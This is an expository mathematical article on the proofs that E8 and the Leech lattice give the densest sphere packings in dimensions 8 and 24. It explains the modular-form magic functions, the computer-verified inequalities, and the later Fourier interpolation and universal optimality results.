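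On the paths from −1 and 1, the minus sign comes from the rule for ψT. On the imaginary axis, it comes from reversing the path, because the weights on the two halves, −2ψI and −2ψS, have the same sign. For a, the weights were −2z²φ₀(−1/z) and 2φ₀(z), which have opposite signs, so reversing the path restored the original integrals.

The proof that b is a Schwartz function also follows the one for a. At height s above −1, the weight has size |ψI(is)| = s²|ψS(i/s)|, which is at most a constant times e^(−π/s) for s ≤ 1. The Gaussian contributes e^(−πr²s), and 1/s + r²s is at least 2r, so the product is at most a constant times e^(−2πr). The bound for a was smaller, e^(−2√2πr), because φ₀ starts with q and ψS with q^(1/2). The paths start on the real line, where the modular forms are undefined, so the proof has to use their limits there. This is easy on paper, but *Progress in Formalizing Sphere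 Packing in Dimension 8* (2026) identifies it as a particular difficulty in the Lean version.

### Combining a and b

Setting z = it in the sine formula gives dz = i dt, so for r > √2

b(r) = −4i·sin²(πr²/2) · ∫ ψI(it) e^(−πr²t) dt from 0 to ∞.

For large t, ψI(it) is e^(2πt) + 144 plus terms that decay at least as fast as e^(−πt). Integrating the first two terms separately extends the formula to all r ≥ 0:

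b(r) = −4i·sin²(πr²/2) · [ 1/(π(r² − 2)) + 144/(πr²) + ∫ (ψI(it) − e^(2πt) − 144) e^(−πr²t) dt ].

Near r = 0 this is approximately −144πi·r², so b(0) = 0. Near r = √2 it is approximately −πi(r² − 2), so b has a simple root there with slope −2√2·πi. b keeps the double roots of the sine factor at √4, √6 and so on.

The slope of g₋ at √2, which has to be −√2/120, determines how much of b to use. Dividing −√2/120 by −2√2·πi gives the factor 1/(240πi) = −i/(240π). The complete function is therefore

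g = (πi/8640)·a − (i/(240π))·b.

Viazovska's preprint, her published article in the *Annals of Mathematics* and *Sphere Packing in Lean* all print +i/(240π). The plus sign is an error that starts with a lost minus sign in the step dz = i dt, and it would exchange g and ĝ.

The coefficient of r² was not used to choose the factor, so it provides a check. The part g₋ contributes

−(i/(240π)) · (−144πi)r² = −(3/5)r²,

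and g₊ = 1 − (21/10)r² + …. Adding and subtracting the two parts gives

g(r) = 1 − (27/10)r² + … and ĝ(r) = 1 − (3/2)r² + …,

exactly the coefficients that Cohn and Miller had conjectured from their numerical work. In particular, g(0) = ĝ(0) = 1.

### Reducing the signs to two inequalities

For r > √2, both parts of g are a sine factor times an integral over t, so they combine into one formula:

g(r) = (π/2160)·sin²(πr²/2) · ∫ A(t) e^(−πr²t) dt,

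A(t) = −t²φ₀(i/t) − (36/π²)·ψI(it).

Since ĝ = g₊ − g₋, the formula for ĝ has B in place of A, where

B(t) = −t²φ₀(i/t) + (36/π²)·ψI(it).

The sine factor is squared and the exponential is positive, so if A(t) < 0 for every t > 0, then g(r) ≤ 0 for every r > √2. Similarly, if B(t) > 0 for every t > 0, then ĝ(r) ≥ 0 wherever its integral converges.

The two integrals converge in different ranges, and these are exactly the ranges the packing bound needs. For large t,

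A(t) ≈ −(72/π²)e^(2πt) + (8640/π)t − 23328/π²,

B(t) ≈ (8640/π)t − 12960/π².

Because of the e^(2πt) term, the integral for g diverges when r ≤ √2. The formula therefore does not make g negative near the origin, which would contradict g(0) = 1. In B the exponentials cancel, so the integral for ĝ converges for every r > 0. Both sides of the formula for ĝ are analytic, so it holds for all these r, and the positivity of B gives ĝ ≥ 0 for all of them. The conjectured coefficients also appear here, as 23328/8640 = 27/10 and 12960/8640 = 3/2.

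The inequality for A is easy to prove because φ₀(i/t) and ψI(it) are both positive, which makes A(t) a sum of two negative terms. In B the terms have opposite signs, so the proof must show that the second is always larger in absolute value.

It does so at both ends. For large t, the linear term (8640/π)t makes B positive. This term comes from φ₋₂, so it too goes back to the correction term of E2. For small t, the rule ψI(it) = −t²ψS(i/t) gives

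B(t) = −t²·[φ₀(i/t) + (36/π²)·ψS(i/t)].

When t is small, φ₀(i/t) is about 518400e^(−2π/t) and ψS(i/t) is about −10240e^(−π/t). The second is far larger in absolute value, so B(t) is close to (368640/π²)t²e^(−π/t), which is positive.

In between, at t = 1, both terms can be worked out by hand. Since E6(i) = 0, the discriminant is Δ(i) = E4(i)³/1728, and

φ₀(i) = 1728·E2(i)²/E4(i) = 1728·(9/π²)/1.45576 ≈ 1082.4.

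For the other term, the rules at z = i give θ01⁴(i) = θ10⁴(i), and by the Jacobi identity each is half of θ00⁴(i). Therefore v(i) = 0, and

ψI(i) = h(i) = 768/θ00⁴(i) ≈ 768/1.3932 ≈ 551.2.

Multiplying 551.2 by 36/π² ≈ 3.648 gives about 2010.7. So

A(1) ≈ −1082.4 − 2010.7 ≈ −3093,

B(1) ≈ −1082.4 + 2010.7 ≈ 928.

B can't be adjusted if it fails somewhere, because the cancellation of e^(2πt) fixes the ratio of the two terms and the condition g(0) = 1 fixes the overall scale. Cohn remarks that the construction has just enough flexibility to complete the proof in a unique way.

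### Viazovska's computer check

Viazovska replaces A and B by short sums of exponentials and bounds what she leaves out, because calculations at individual values of t cannot prove an inequality for all t. She treats A the same way as B, without using the positivity of A's two parts.

She splits the range at t = 1. For t ≤ 1, she expands in powers of e^(−π/t) and keeps the first five. The sum for B is

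t²·[ (368640/π²)e^(−π/t) − 518400e^(−2π/t) + (45121536/π²)e^(−3π/t) − 31104000e^(−4π/t) + (1739833344/π²)e^(−5π/t) ].

The odd powers come from ψS and the even ones from φ₀. For t ≥ 1, she instead uses the series in e^(−πt), again up to the fifth power, together with the growing terms. This sum is longer because φ₀, φ₋₂, φ₋₄ and ψI all contribute. Splitting at t = 1 keeps the exponential in use at or below e^(−π) ≈ 0.043.

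To control the omitted terms, Viazovska uses explicit formulas for the coefficients of weakly holomorphic forms. They show that the coefficient of qⁿ in each of the series is at most 2e^(4π√n) in size. The coefficients therefore grow quickly, but the exponentials they multiply shrink faster. For t ≥ 1, everything she omitted from B adds up to at most

(t² + (12/π)t + 36/π²) · Σ 2e^(2√2π√n) e^(−πnt), summed over n ≥ 6.

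For t ≤ 1 she has a similar bound, with e^(−πn/t) and without the middle term in the first factor.

Both error bounds are largest at t = 1, so this is a good place to see how much room the method has.

| Series for B at t = 1 | Value of the short sum | Bound on the omitted terms |
|---|---|---|
| in powers of e^(−π/t) | 933.0 | 226 |
| in powers of e^(−πt) | 927.4 | 411 |

The true value is about 928.3, so the actual errors are below 5 and 1. The bounds are crude, but either is small enough to show that B(1) is positive.

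Viazovska then uses interval arithmetic to check that, over each whole range, the short sum has the right sign and is larger in absolute value than the error bound. The computer stores an interval that contains the exact number instead of a rounded value, and every operation produces an interval that contains the exact result. If the interval computed for the short sum over a small range of t lies entirely above zero, the sum is positive for every t in that range. The checks succeed for both functions, so A(t) < 0 and B(t) > 0 for all t > 0. The paper gives the sums and the bounds but not the computation.

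Cohn wrote in his 2017 article that no simple proof of the two inequalities was known, but mathematicians later found proofs by hand. Checking the inequalities takes far less computation than Hales's proof in dimension 3, because they involve two explicit functions of one variable.

### The optimal packing and its uniqueness

The function g now satisfies every condition of the linear programming bound with r = √2, the value at which the bound equals the density of E8. Therefore

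Δ₈ = π⁴/384 ≈ 0.25367.

Because the inequality for A is strict, the integral of A(t)e^(−πr²t) is strictly negative for r > √2, so g(r) can be zero only where the sine factor is zero, at r = √4, √6, √8 and so on. This was the hypothesis still unproven in the uniqueness argument that Cohn and Elkies published in 2003. As Viazovska notes, E8 is therefore the unique periodic packing of maximal density, where packings that differ only by scaling, rotation, reflection or translation count as the same.

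### Reception

Viazovska was a postdoctoral researcher in Berlin when she posted her proof. Proofs about sphere packing had a reputation for being long and hard to check, and Hales's had taken years to verify. Several people understood Viazovska's within a few days. Cohn suggests judging a proof's complexity by how long mathematicians take to digest it, and by that standard he calls hers "remarkably simple". The *Annals of Mathematics* received the paper on 8 April 2016 and published it in 2017.

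It was her first publication on sphere packing, but she had already worked on both modular forms and arrangements of points. Her doctoral adviser in Bonn was Don Zagier, whose lectures on modular forms she cites for the properties of E2 and the theta functions. In 2013 she, Andriy Bondarenko and Danylo Radchenko had published a result on spherical designs, finite sets of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. They showed that such sets exist with as few points as a lower bound from 1977 allows, up to a constant factor. In the published paper on dimension 8, Viazovska thanks Bondarenko for suggesting that she work on the problem.

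Specialists who had looked for the function themselves praised Viazovska's solution. When Cohn and Elkies proposed their method in 1999, Cohn thought the problem in dimensions 8 and 24 was almost solved. *The magic of 8 and 24* (2022) quotes his later recollection that their inability to find the functions was "extremely frustrating", and calls Viazovska's solution "truly striking". De Laat and Vallentin described the existence of the magic function as a "spectacular discovery".

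Cohn regards the conditions on φ₀ and ψI as the heart of the paper. He calls them arcane and says it is far from obvious that they lead to eigenfunctions, though checking this takes only a few pages. Viazovska received the 2016 Salem Prize for her work on dimensions 8 and 24.

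## One week later: the Leech lattice in dimension 24

On the night Viazovska posted her proof, Cohn emailed to congratulate her, and in the emails that followed he asked whether her method could also handle the Leech lattice. Her first thought was "I am already tired and I deserve some rest", but she tried to be useful, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sphere Packing Solved in Higher Dimensions* (2016). Kumar, Miller and Radchenko joined them. Radchenko had worked on dimension 8 with Viazovska and Bondarenko before moving on to other problems, and Cohn had searched for magic functions numerically with both Kumar and Miller.

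The five worked in different places and kept in touch by phone, email and Skype. Miller described the week in an interview with de Laat and Vallentin. On Tuesday morning the team began to connect Viazovska's paper with Cohn and Miller's numerical results. By Wednesday they had rewritten her modular forms as quotients, which showed them what the q-series of the new forms had to look like. On Thursday they had the right space of forms and a program to search it. They found the function with eigenvalue +1 that night and the one with eigenvalue −1 on Friday morning. Graphs suggested that the signs were right, but the team still had to prove it rigorously. The finished 12-page paper appeared online on Monday 21 March, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it in May 2017.

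Cohn and Kumar had already proved in 2004 that the Leech lattice is the densest lattice in dimension 24, though the *Annals* didn't publish the proof until 2009. Nobody had identified the densest lattice in a new dimension since Blichfeldt in 1935. According to Quanta Magazine, their nearly exact bound for general packings was also good enough for error-correcting codes, so the later exact result has no practical consequences there.

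### What changes with the dimension

As in dimension 8, the proof builds the magic function f from two eigenfunctions, f₊ and f₋, with the same sine factor. From here on, a, b, φ and ψI stand for the 24-dimensional versions.

In dimension 24 the Fourier transform of e^(πi|x|²z) is z⁻¹² e^(πi|y|²(−1/z)), so the substitution w = −1/z gives each path integral a factor w¹⁰, compared with w² in dimension 8. The weights of the modular forms must compensate for this factor. In dimension n they are 4 − n/2 for the eigenvalue +1 and 2 − n/2 for the eigenvalue −1.

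The simple root of f moves from √2 to 2, and f no longer needs a root at √2. The stretching argument used for E8 gives 196560 · 2 · f′(2) = −24, so f′(2) = −1/16380. Since f̂ has slope 0 at 2, f₊ and f₋ each have slope −1/32760 there.

The sine factor has a double root at r = 2, and the integral must cancel one of these roots. The weight therefore needs a term e^(4πt), which contributes 1/(π(r² − 4)) to the integral. At z = it, this term is q⁻². Dividing by Δ produces only q⁻¹, so the denominator has to be Δ².

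| | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in the transform of the Gaussian | z⁻⁴ | z⁻¹² |
| Factor after substituting w = −1/z | w² | w¹⁰ |
| Weight of the form for eigenvalue +1 | 0 | −8 |
| Weight of the form for eigenvalue −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Denominator | Δ | Δ² |
| Single root of the magic function | √2 | 2 |

### The form φ

For r > 2, Cohn, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24*, define

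a(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) · ∫ φ(−1/z) z¹⁰ e^(πir²z) dz from 0 to i∞,

where φ is a weakly holomorphic quasimodular form of weight −8 and depth 2. Its rule is

z⁸φ(−1/z) = φ(z) + φ₁(z)/z + φ₂(z)/z²,

with φ, φ₁ and φ₂ all of period 1. Multiplying by z² gives

z¹⁰φ(−1/z) = z²φ(z) + zφ₁(z) + φ₂(z),

and the second difference of the right side is 2φ(z), just as in dimension 8. The contour argument then goes through unchanged and shows that â = a.

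It remains to choose φ. The numerator Δ²φ has weight −8 + 24 = 16 and depth at most 2, so it has the form

αE4⁴ + βE4E6² + γE4²E6E2 + δE4³E2² + εE6²E2².

This space is five-dimensional, and the growth of the weight for large t narrows it down. The terms t²e^(4πt) and te^(4πt) would remove the root at 2, t²e^(2πt) would make the function a infinite at √2, and t² would make it infinite at 0. A term te^(2πt) was forbidden in dimension 8 because it removes the root at √2, but here removing that root is desirable.

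The three terms with t² come from the coefficients of q⁻², q⁻¹ and 1 in φ. They vanish if the numerator has no terms in 1, q and q². Expanding the five products and cancelling common factors gives

1. α + β + γ + δ + ε = 0,
2. 20α − 16β − γ + 14δ − 22ε = 0,
3. 410α − 22β − 227γ + 168δ + 312ε = 0.

The term te^(4πt) comes from the coefficient of q⁻² in φ₁, which vanishes if

4. γ + 2δ + 2ε = 0.

Equations 1, 2 and 4 give α = ε, β = δ and γ = −2(δ + ε). Equation 3 then reduces to 1176ε + 600δ = 0, or 49ε = −25δ. Taking δ = −49 and ε = 25 gives

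φ = (25E4⁴ − 49E4E6² + 48E4²E6E2 − 49E4³E2² + 25E6²E2²)/Δ²

= −3657830400q − 314573414400q² − 13716864000000q³ − …

The team first found φ by searching the five-dimensional space for a form that reproduced the rational numbers Cohn and Miller had conjectured. The values and slopes of a at 0, √2 and 2 come directly from coefficients of q-series, so each conjectured number gives a linear equation for α, …, ε. Miller stressed in the interview that the search needed no floating-point arithmetic, because he and Cohn had already guessed the exact fractions behind their decimals. The team noticed only in retrospect that the growth conditions are enough.

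To read off these values, set z = it. For large t,

t¹⁰φ(i/t) = −(864/π²)e^(4πt) + (725760/π)te^(2πt) − (2218752/π²)e^(2πt) + (113218560/π)t − 223140096/π² + …,

where the omitted terms decay. As in dimension 8, integrating the growing terms separately extends the formula for a to all r ≥ 0, and their poles cancel roots of the sine factor. The term in t gives a(0) = 113218560i/π, and the term in te^(2πt) gives a(√2) = 725760i/π. The first term gives a(2) = 0 and a′(2) = −3456i/π. Dividing by a(0), we get f₊ with

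- f₊(r) = 1 − (3587/1820)r² + … near 0,
- f₊(√2) = 1/156,
- f₊′(2) = −1/32760.

The last of these is the slope that the stretching argument requires.

### The form ψI

The second function is

b(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) · ∫ ψI(z) e^(πir²z) dz from 0 to i∞

for r > 2, where ψI is a weakly holomorphic modular form of weight −10 for Γ(2). With ψT(z) = ψI(z + 1) and ψS(z) = z¹⁰ψI(−1/z), the condition for b̂ = −b is again ψS + ψT = ψI.

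The numerator Δ²ψI is a modular form of weight 14 for Γ(2). Such forms make up an eight-dimensional space, spanned by the products of seven factors, each θ01⁴ or θ10⁴. Cohn and colleagues report that the condition ψS + ψT = ψI reduces this space to three dimensions. They then require ψI(it) to grow no faster than e^(4πt) for large t and to shrink like t¹⁰e^(−π/t) as t tends to 0, which fixes ψI up to scale.

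By hand it is easier to use the conditions in the opposite order. Write x = θ01⁴ and y = θ10⁴, and let P(x, y) be the numerator of ψI, a polynomial in which every term has degree 7. The substitution z → −1/z exchanges x and y apart from signs and powers of z, so the numerator of ψS is −P(y, x). For ψI(it) to shrink as required, ψS must start with q^(1/2). Since Δ² starts with q², its numerator must start with q^(5/2). The series for y starts with 16q^(1/2) and the one for x with 1, so every term of P(y, x) must contain y⁵. Therefore

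P(x, y) = x⁵(c₀x² + c₁xy + c₂y²).

The substitution z → z + 1 turns y into −y and, by the Jacobi identity, x into x + y. The condition ψS + ψT = ψI becomes

P(x + y, −y) = P(x, y) + P(y, x).

Comparing the coefficients of x⁶y gives 7c₀ − c₁ = c₁, and those of x⁴y³ give 35c₀ − 15c₁ + 5c₂ = 0. So c₁ = c₂ = 7c₀/2, and the remaining coefficients then agree as well. With c₀ = 2,

ψI = (2θ01²⁸ + 7θ01²⁴θ10⁴ + 7θ01²⁰θ10⁸)/Δ²

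= 2q⁻² − 464q⁻¹ + 172128 − 3670016q^(1/2) + 47238464q − …,

ψS = −(2θ10²⁸ + 7θ10²⁴θ01⁴ + 7θ10²⁰θ01⁸)/Δ²

= −7340032q^(1/2) − 918552576q^(3/2) − …

As in dimension 8, the series for ψI has no negative half-integer powers of q, whose poles the sine factor could not cancel.

Without E2, no terms have a factor t, so b vanishes at 0 and √2 as well as at 2. Near 0, b is approximately −172128πi·r², and its slope at 2 is −8πi.

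### The magic function and its special values

Dividing a by a(0) gives f₊. To give f₋ the slope −1/32760 at 2, we multiply b by 1/(262080πi) = −i/(262080π). The magic function is therefore

f = −(πi/113218560)·a − (i/(262080π))·b.

The coefficient of r² in f₋ is −172128/262080 = −1793/2730. Adding it to −3587/1820 gives −14347/5460, and subtracting it gives −205/156. Cohn and Miller had conjectured these two fractions for f and f̂.

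| | f | f̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Value at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient of r² | −14347/5460 | −205/156 |
| Value at √2 | 1/156 | 1/156 |
| Slope at √2 | −146√2/4095 | −5√2/117 |
| Value at 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope at 2 | −1/16380 | 0 |

The two values at √2 agree because b(√2) = 0. Poisson summation gives another reason. Take three copies of E8 in mutually perpendicular eight-dimensional spaces. Together they span an even unimodular lattice in dimension 24 with 720 vectors of length √2. Summing f and f̂ over this lattice gives

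1 + 720·f(√2) = 1 + 720·f̂(√2),

since both functions vanish at all longer vectors. The argument doesn't say what the common value is, and for the packing bound it only matters that f̂(√2) is not negative.

### Where the formula for the transform fails

For r > 2, both parts of f combine into

f(r) = sin²(πr²/2) · ∫ A(t) e^(−πr²t) dt,

A(t) = (π/28304640)·t¹⁰φ(i/t) − (1/(65520π))·ψI(it),

with t running from 0 to ∞. The formula for f̂ has B(t) in place of A(t), where B is the same expression with a plus sign before the second term. As before, A(t) < 0 for all t > 0 would give f ≤ 0 beyond 2, and B(t) > 0 would give f̂ ≥ 0 wherever the integral for f̂ converges.

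In dimension 8 that integral converged for every r > 0, because the exponentials in B cancelled completely. Here only e^(4πt) cancels. For large t,

B(t) ≈ T(t) = (1/39)te^(2πt) − (10/(117π))e^(2πt),

with an error that grows only linearly. The integral therefore converges only for r > √2. No argument could stretch it further, because the sine factor would then force f̂(√2) = 0, but f̂(√2) = 1/156. In fact the term that causes the trouble also produces this value. The integral of te^(2πt)/39 is 1/(39π²(r² − 2)²), and near √2 the sine factor is about π²(r² − 2)²/4. Their product is 1/(4·39) = 1/156.

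So positivity of B proves f̂ ≥ 0 only from √2 onwards, and the bound also needs it between 0 and √2. Cohn and colleagues repair this by splitting off T for t ≥ 1. When r > √2, its contribution is

∫ T(t) e^(−πr²t) dt from 1 to ∞ = ((10 − 3π)(2 − r²) + 3)/(117π²(r² − 2)²) · e^(−π(r² − 2)).

The right side also makes sense for r < √2, where it is positive because 10 is greater than 3π. What remains of the integral for f̂ is

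∫ B(t) e^(−πr²t) dt from 0 to 1, plus ∫ (B(t) − T(t)) e^(−πr²t) dt from 1 to ∞,

and both pieces converge for every r > 0. By analytic continuation, f̂(r) is the sine factor times the sum of the explicit expression and these two integrals, also below √2. If B(t) > 0 for t ≤ 1 and B(t) > T(t) for t ≥ 1, all three parts are positive there, and f̂(r) ≥ 0.

The q-series make the second condition plausible, since B(t) − T(t) is approximately 4t − 205/(39π) for large t. At t = 1, without this approximation, B(1) ≈ 1.05 and T(1) ≈ −0.84.

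### Three inequalities and Sturm's theorem

The rule for ψI gives ψI(it) = −t¹⁰ψS(i/t), so A and B can both be written in terms of φ and ψS at the point i/t:

A(t) = (π/28304640)·t¹⁰·[φ(i/t) + (432/π²)·ψS(i/t)],

B(t) = (π/28304640)·t¹⁰·[φ(i/t) − (432/π²)·ψS(i/t)].

Every theta function in the formula for ψS is real and non-zero on the imaginary axis, so ψS is negative there. For A, it is then enough to show that φ is also negative. In dimension 8, the sign of the corresponding form was obvious because its numerator was a perfect square. The numerator of φ is not a perfect square and its terms have mixed signs, so three inequalities need proof.

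| Inequality | Range | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| φ(it) < 0 | t > 0 | f ≤ 0 beyond 2 |
| φ(it) − (432/π²)·ψS(it) > 0 | t > 0 | f̂ ≥ 0 beyond √2 |
| B(t) > T(t) | t ≥ 1 | with the second, f̂ ≥ 0 below √2 |

None of the inequalities is close to failing at t = 1, where φ is about −8.0 million and (432/π²)·ψS is about −17.5 million. The left side of the second inequality is therefore about 9.5 million.

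Viazovska had used interval arithmetic for her two inequalities. The new proof uses exact fractions and Sturm's theorem, which counts the distinct real roots of a polynomial p in an interval. The theorem uses a sequence that starts with p and its derivative. Each later polynomial is minus the remainder when the polynomial two places before it is divided by the one just before it. The number of roots in the interval is the number of sign changes along the sequence at the left end minus the number at the right end. For p = x² − 2, the sequence is x² − 2, 2x, 2. Its signs are −, +, + at x = 1 and +, +, + at x = 2, so the number of sign changes drops from one to zero and there is exactly one root between 1 and 2. If p has rational coefficients, a computer can do these calculations without rounding.

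The first step in reducing the inequality to one about a polynomial is to multiply it by Δ², which is positive on the imaginary axis. This removes the denominators and leaves series whose coefficients grow only like a power of n. For example, the coefficient of qⁿ in E4 is at most 240(n + 1)⁴. Combining such bounds shows that the coefficient of qⁿ in Δ²φ is at most 513200655360(n + 1)²⁰ in absolute value. This bound is very loose, but q < 1/535 for t ≥ 1, so the terms still shrink quickly, and all those from q⁵⁰ onwards add up to at most 10⁻⁵⁰q⁶.

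Cohn, Kumar, Miller, Radchenko and Viazovska keep the terms of Δ²φ below q⁵⁰ and add 10⁻⁵⁰q⁶ as an upper bound for the rest. Sturm's theorem shows that the resulting polynomial has no root between 0 and 1/535. The polynomial is negative for small q because its first term is −3657830400q³. So φ(it) < 0 for all t ≥ 1.

For t ≤ 1 they replace t by 1/t and use the rule for φ(−1/z). The inequality to prove becomes

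−t²φ(it) + itφ₁(it) + φ₂(it) > 0 for t ≥ 1.

This expression contains factors of t and π, so it is not yet a polynomial in q with rational coefficients. The proof replaces π by a fraction slightly above or below it, correct to ten decimal places, choosing whichever makes the expression smaller. It bounds t similarly, between 1 and 1/(23q^(1/2)), since te^(−πt) is at most e^(−π) < 1/23. This leaves a polynomial in q^(1/2), which Sturm's theorem shows is positive between 0 and 1/23.

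The second inequality also splits at t = 1, and the third concerns only t ≥ 1, so there are five such checks. The truncation at q⁵⁰ and the error bound 10⁻⁵⁰q⁶ work in all five. The authors published their code, written for the free computer algebra system PARI/GP, and note that the calculations could be repeated in any other computer algebra system. They preferred proofs that were easy to describe and did not try to shorten them. Other mathematicians later found proofs that need less computation. Scientific American reports that the AI system Gauss has since translated the whole paper into about 120,000 lines of Lean code, using only the paper.

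### The optimal packing and its uniqueness

With these inequalities, f satisfies the conditions of the linear programming bound with r = 2, so no packing in dimension 24 is denser than the Leech lattice:

Δ₂₄ = π¹²/12! ≈ 0.0019295743.

Because A(t) is strictly negative, the only roots of f beyond 2 are √6, √8, √10 and so on. The uniqueness argument of Cohn and Elkies therefore applies here too. It shows that the centres of any equally dense periodic packing, scaled to one per unit volume, form an even unimodular lattice. There are 24 such lattices in dimension 24, but no two centres are closer than 2, so this one has no vectors of length √2. By Conway's 1969 theorem, it is the Leech lattice.

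Mirror images again count as the same packing. This matters because the Leech lattice, unlike E8, is chiral, meaning that none of its symmetries reverses orientation. It therefore has a left-handed and a right-handed form, as Cohn points out, and both are optimal.

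## 2017 to 2022: interpolation formulas, universal optimality and the Fields Medal

The magic functions for E8 and the Leech lattice came from lists of required roots. While working on dimension 8, Viazovska conjectured that such a list leaves only one possible function. Cohn recounts that she also made the bolder conjecture that, in dimension 8, the values and slopes of f and f̂ at √2, √4, √6 and so on determine every radial Schwartz function f.

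Mathematicians already knew one way to recover a function from its values at separate points, the Whittaker–Shannon formula. If f̂ is zero outside the interval from −w/2 to w/2, then

f(x) = Σ f(k/w) · sin(π(wx − k))/(π(wx − k)), summed over all integers k.

This formula doesn't apply even to a Gaussian, whose Fourier transform is never zero, and Cohn and Elkies had already ruled out a magic function of this kind for E8.

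### Values at the square roots of whole numbers

Radchenko and Viazovska (2017), in *Fourier interpolation on the real line*, proved a one-dimensional version that uses values but no slopes. They constructed even Schwartz functions c₀, c₁, c₂, … such that

f(x) = Σ f(√n)·cₙ(x) + Σ f̂(√n)·ĉₙ(x), summed over n ≥ 0,

for every even Schwartz function f on the line and every x. In particular, if f and f̂ both vanish at √n for every n ≥ 0, then f is zero everywhere.

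The values f(√n) and f̂(√n) are not completely independent, because Poisson summation over the integers relates them. Radchenko and Viazovska proved that this is the only restriction apart from rapid decay. The relation is also the case x = 0 of their formula. At that point c₀ and ĉ₀ equal ½, while cₙ = −1 and ĉₙ = 1 if n is a non-zero perfect square. All the other basis functions vanish there, which leaves

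f(0) = ½f(0) + ½f̂(0) − f(1) − f(2) − … + f̂(1) + f̂(2) + …

Moving the values of f to one side gives half of the Poisson summation formula.

Each cₙ is half the sum of two Fourier eigenfunctions, one with eigenvalue +1 and one with eigenvalue −1. Both have the form

½ ∫ g(z) e^(πix²z) dz, along the semicircle from −1 to 1,

where g is a weakly holomorphic modular form of weight 3/2. It has period 2, and z → −1/z changes it only by the usual factor for this weight and, for the eigenvalue −1, a sign. The Fourier transform replaces z by −1/z in the Gaussian, so this rule makes the integral an eigenfunction.

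The period gives control over the values. At x = √m the exponential is e^(πimz), which also has period 2, and integrating over one full period picks out the coefficient of q^(−m/2) in g. Radchenko and Viazovska choose g so that its only negative power of q is q^(−n/2), with coefficient 1. The eigenfunction is then 1 at √n and 0 at every other √m with m ≥ 1. For the eigenvalue +1, the first two choices of g are

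θ00³ and θ00³·(1/J − 30), where J = θ01⁴θ10⁴/(16θ00⁸) = q^(1/2) − 24q + …

The number 30 removes the constant term from the second form.

Cohn gives an example of the same construction in dimension 8. The form there has weight −2 and begins

q⁻¹ + 8q^(−1/2) − 240 − 6176q^(1/2) − …,

so the integral is an eigenfunction with value −240 at 0, 8 at 1, 1 at √2 and 0 at √3, √4 and so on. Its eigenvalue is −1, so by Poisson summation its values over any self-dual lattice of volume 1 must add up to zero. For E8 the sum is −240 + 240·1 = 0. For the integer lattice, which has 16 vectors of length 1 and 112 of length √2, it is −240 + 16·8 + 112·1 = 0.

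Uniqueness has one exception for odd functions on the line. The nonzero function sin(πx²)/sinh(πx) and its Fourier transform both vanish at 0 and at every ±√n. Ramanujan had already shown that the transform is a constant multiple of the function. Radchenko and Viazovska proved that every Schwartz function that vanishes at these points, and whose transform does too, is a multiple of it.

The formula for the line has no known application to sphere packing, but *From sphere packing to Fourier interpolation* (2024) calls it remarkable that such a basic fact of Fourier analysis remained unknown until well into the 21st century. Related formulas soon followed. *Fourier interpolation from spheres* (2020) extends the result to non-radial functions in higher dimensions, using their values on whole spheres. *Perturbed interpolation formulae and applications* (2020) describes a version by Bondarenko,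 Radchenko and Seip whose sample points come from the zeros of L-functions, relatives of the Riemann zeta function. *Higher Fourier interpolation on the plane* (2021) uses higher derivatives at new sets of points. According to *Fourier interpolation in dimensions 3 and 4 and real-variable Kloosterman sums* (2025), the linear relations between the values at √n correspond to a finite-dimensional space of modular forms. The basis functions are hard to picture from their definition, and *The basis functions of Fourier interpolation* (2025) works out how they behave for small and large x.

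### Values and slopes in dimensions 8 and 24

Viazovska's conjecture also involves slopes, which makes it harder to prove. The five authors of the Leech lattice paper settled it two years later. Cohn, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Universal optimality of the E8 and Leech lattices and interpolation formulas*, proved that every radial Schwartz function f in dimension 8 or 24 satisfies

f(x) = Σ f(√(2k))·aₖ(x) + Σ f′(√(2k))·bₖ(x) + Σ f̂(√(2k))·âₖ(x) + Σ f̂′(√(2k))·b̂ₖ(x).

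The sums start at k = 1 in dimension 8 and at k = 2 in dimension 24, which correspond to the shortest nonzero vectors of the two lattices. The basis functions aₖ and bₖ are radial Schwartz functions that do not depend on f.

Here the data satisfy no linear relation at all. Any four sequences that decay faster than every power of k are the values and slopes of exactly one f and its transform. Poisson summation does not contradict this, because it also involves f(0) and f̂(0), which are not among the data. Instead, it provides the case x = 0 of the formula. In dimension 8, the stretching argument that gave the slope of the magic function, applied to f̂, yields

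f(0) = −Σ f(x) − ⅛ Σ |x|·(f′(|x|) + f̂′(|x|)), summed over the non-zero x in E8.

The theorem explains the magic functions after the fact. The required roots make all the data zero except for one slope. In dimension 8 this is f′(√2) = −√2/60, and in dimension 24 it is f′(2) = −1/16380. The magic functions must therefore be

- −(√2/60)·b₁ in dimension 8,
- −(1/16380)·b₂ in dimension 24.

They are the only magic functions among radial Schwartz functions with f(0) = 1. The theorem also explains why functions with such strict conditions on their roots exist, since it allows any rapidly decaying data. It does not show that f and f̂ have the right signs between the roots, which needs a separate proof.

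Determining a function in this way requires enough points, and on the line the integers are too sparse. Convolving the tent function that gave the exact bound in dimension 1 with any smooth, even, non-negative function b that vanishes outside the interval from −½ to ½ gives a new function that is zero for |x| ≥ 3/2. Its transform still has double roots at all non-zero integers. At the positive integers, only the new function's value and slope at 1 can be non-zero, and these two numbers are not enough to determine b.

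Cohn and colleagues found numerical evidence that similar formulas exist in many, perhaps all, dimensions from 3 upwards, but they know no simple description of the radii these formulas use. They suspect that dimensions 8 and 24 stand out because of their lattices, and that interpolation itself is much more common.

### Least energy for a whole family of forces

The authors wanted the interpolation formula in order to prove a stronger kind of optimality. In sphere packing only the shortest distance between centres matters. Now suppose instead that the centres are particles that repel each other at every distance, and that two particles at distance r have potential energy p(r). In a lattice Λ, the energy per particle is

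Σ p(|x|) over the non-zero x in Λ.

For a periodic configuration, the definition averages this sum over the shifted copies of the lattice, and for other configurations it takes a limit inferior over large balls. The comparison includes only configurations with the same number of points per unit volume, because otherwise the particles could lower their energy by moving apart.

The best arrangement usually depends on p. Cohn and Kumar call a configuration universally optimal if it has the least energy for every p that is a completely monotonic function of squared distance. This means that p(r) = g(r²), where

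g ≥ 0, g′ ≤ 0, g″ ≥ 0, g‴ ≤ 0,

and so on with alternating signs. Inverse powers 1/rˢ and Gaussians e^(−αr²), with s and α positive, are examples.

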